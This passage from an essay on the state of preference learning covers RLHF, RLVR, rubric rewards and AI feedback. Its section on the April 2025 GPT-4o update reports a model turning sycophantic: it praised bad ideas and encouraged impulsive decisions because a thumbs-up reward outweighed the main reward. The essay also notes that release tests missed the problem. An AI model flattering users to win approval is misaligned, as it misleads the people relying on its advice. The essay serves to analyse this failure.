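RLHF is no longer the most fashionable part of post-training, but laboratories still use preference learning. Lambert now divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. He writes that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in the field in early 2023 and is now one piece of it. In December 2025, Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage to add to this mix", which implies that the older stages remained.

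Recipes have also become more specialised. In 2026 several companies, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, described training separate copies of a model for skills such as coding and then combining them. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives each word. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from nine. RLHF was central to the InstructGPT recipe, but it may matter for only some of the skills in a recipe like this.

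But no program can replace a learned reward on questions of taste. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, and the other sympathises first and suggests a single practice run. Both are sensible, but many people would find the second much more helpful. *What Broke & Why* accepts that this kind of helpfulness needs a learned reward, but advises making a task checkable whenever possible. It chose most of its own examples partly because a program could check them. If researchers choose their topics the same way, they will study mathematics and code more than the quality of advice, for reasons much like those behind the software lottery.

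Rubrics are a compromise between the two kinds of reward. Instead of asking which answer is better overall, a team writes a list of criteria for each prompt, gives each one a weight, and has a language model decide which ones an answer meets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out the calculation:

reward = sum of (weight × 1 if the answer meets the criterion, or 0 if it doesn't)

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose of a drug. An answer that does the first and the last scores 1 out of a possible 8. The paper's title states its main conclusion, that training tolerates a fair number of mistakes by the judge. But someone still has to decide how many points each item is worth, and although a rubric makes these judgements easier to see than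 a reward model does, it doesn't show who should make them.

Many smaller teams rely on AI feedback, but Lambert writes that no one outside the leading laboratories knows how those laboratories balance human and AI comparisons. The people these laboratories hire to produce other kinds of data now mostly write prompts or work on tasks that are difficult for the best models. Laboratories also collect judgements from their users by asking them to compare two answers or give a thumbs up or down. They increasingly use preference training to shape a model's character, such as how warm, blunt or talkative it is, to suit a particular product.

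### The GPT-4o update

This went wrong at OpenAI on April 25, 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic. Users quickly noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and later said the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

The company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. For example, the main reward might give a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new reward counts half as much as the main one, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If they count equally,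 the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. A change that looks small to the engineers can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to give.

This was over-optimization in a commercial product, and OpenAI's tests hadn't caught it. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

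Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. Lambert lists it among the common biases in preference data and notes that labelling instructions often don't mention it. He also asks, inspired by John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. In ordinary use of ChatGPT, the same person nearly always does both. An academic group could test this with a few hundred volunteers and two models, but would have to collect new human judgements.

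### Did academics leave?

Many academics who had worked on RLHF language models probably moved to RLVR, since the skills and software transfer easily. But the keyword counts that show GRPO displacing RLHF exaggerate the change, because GRPO is an algorithm that teams can also use with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Papers about rubrics, language-model judges or a model's character may also deal with the same problems without mentioning RLHF, so by 2026 the field may have looked smaller than it was. Terminology had also been misleading in 2023, when a new name made an older field look new.

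Preference training has matured in some ways. Lambert's textbook came out in print in July 2026, and companies treat the method as a routine stage. But Lambert writes that core questions remain open about who produces the comparisons and how their working conditions affect them, and these questions set preference training apart from other kinds of training.

Preference learning has matured as engineering, but a large part of the academic community left before answering the questions about people. RLVR made leaving easier, because mathematics problems have undisputed answers. A researcher with a small budget can test a new version of GRPO without hiring anyone or deciding whose opinion counts. The GPT-4o episode was a failure of preference learning, and it happened in the same months that GRPO was spreading fastest and researchers were leaving that part of training.
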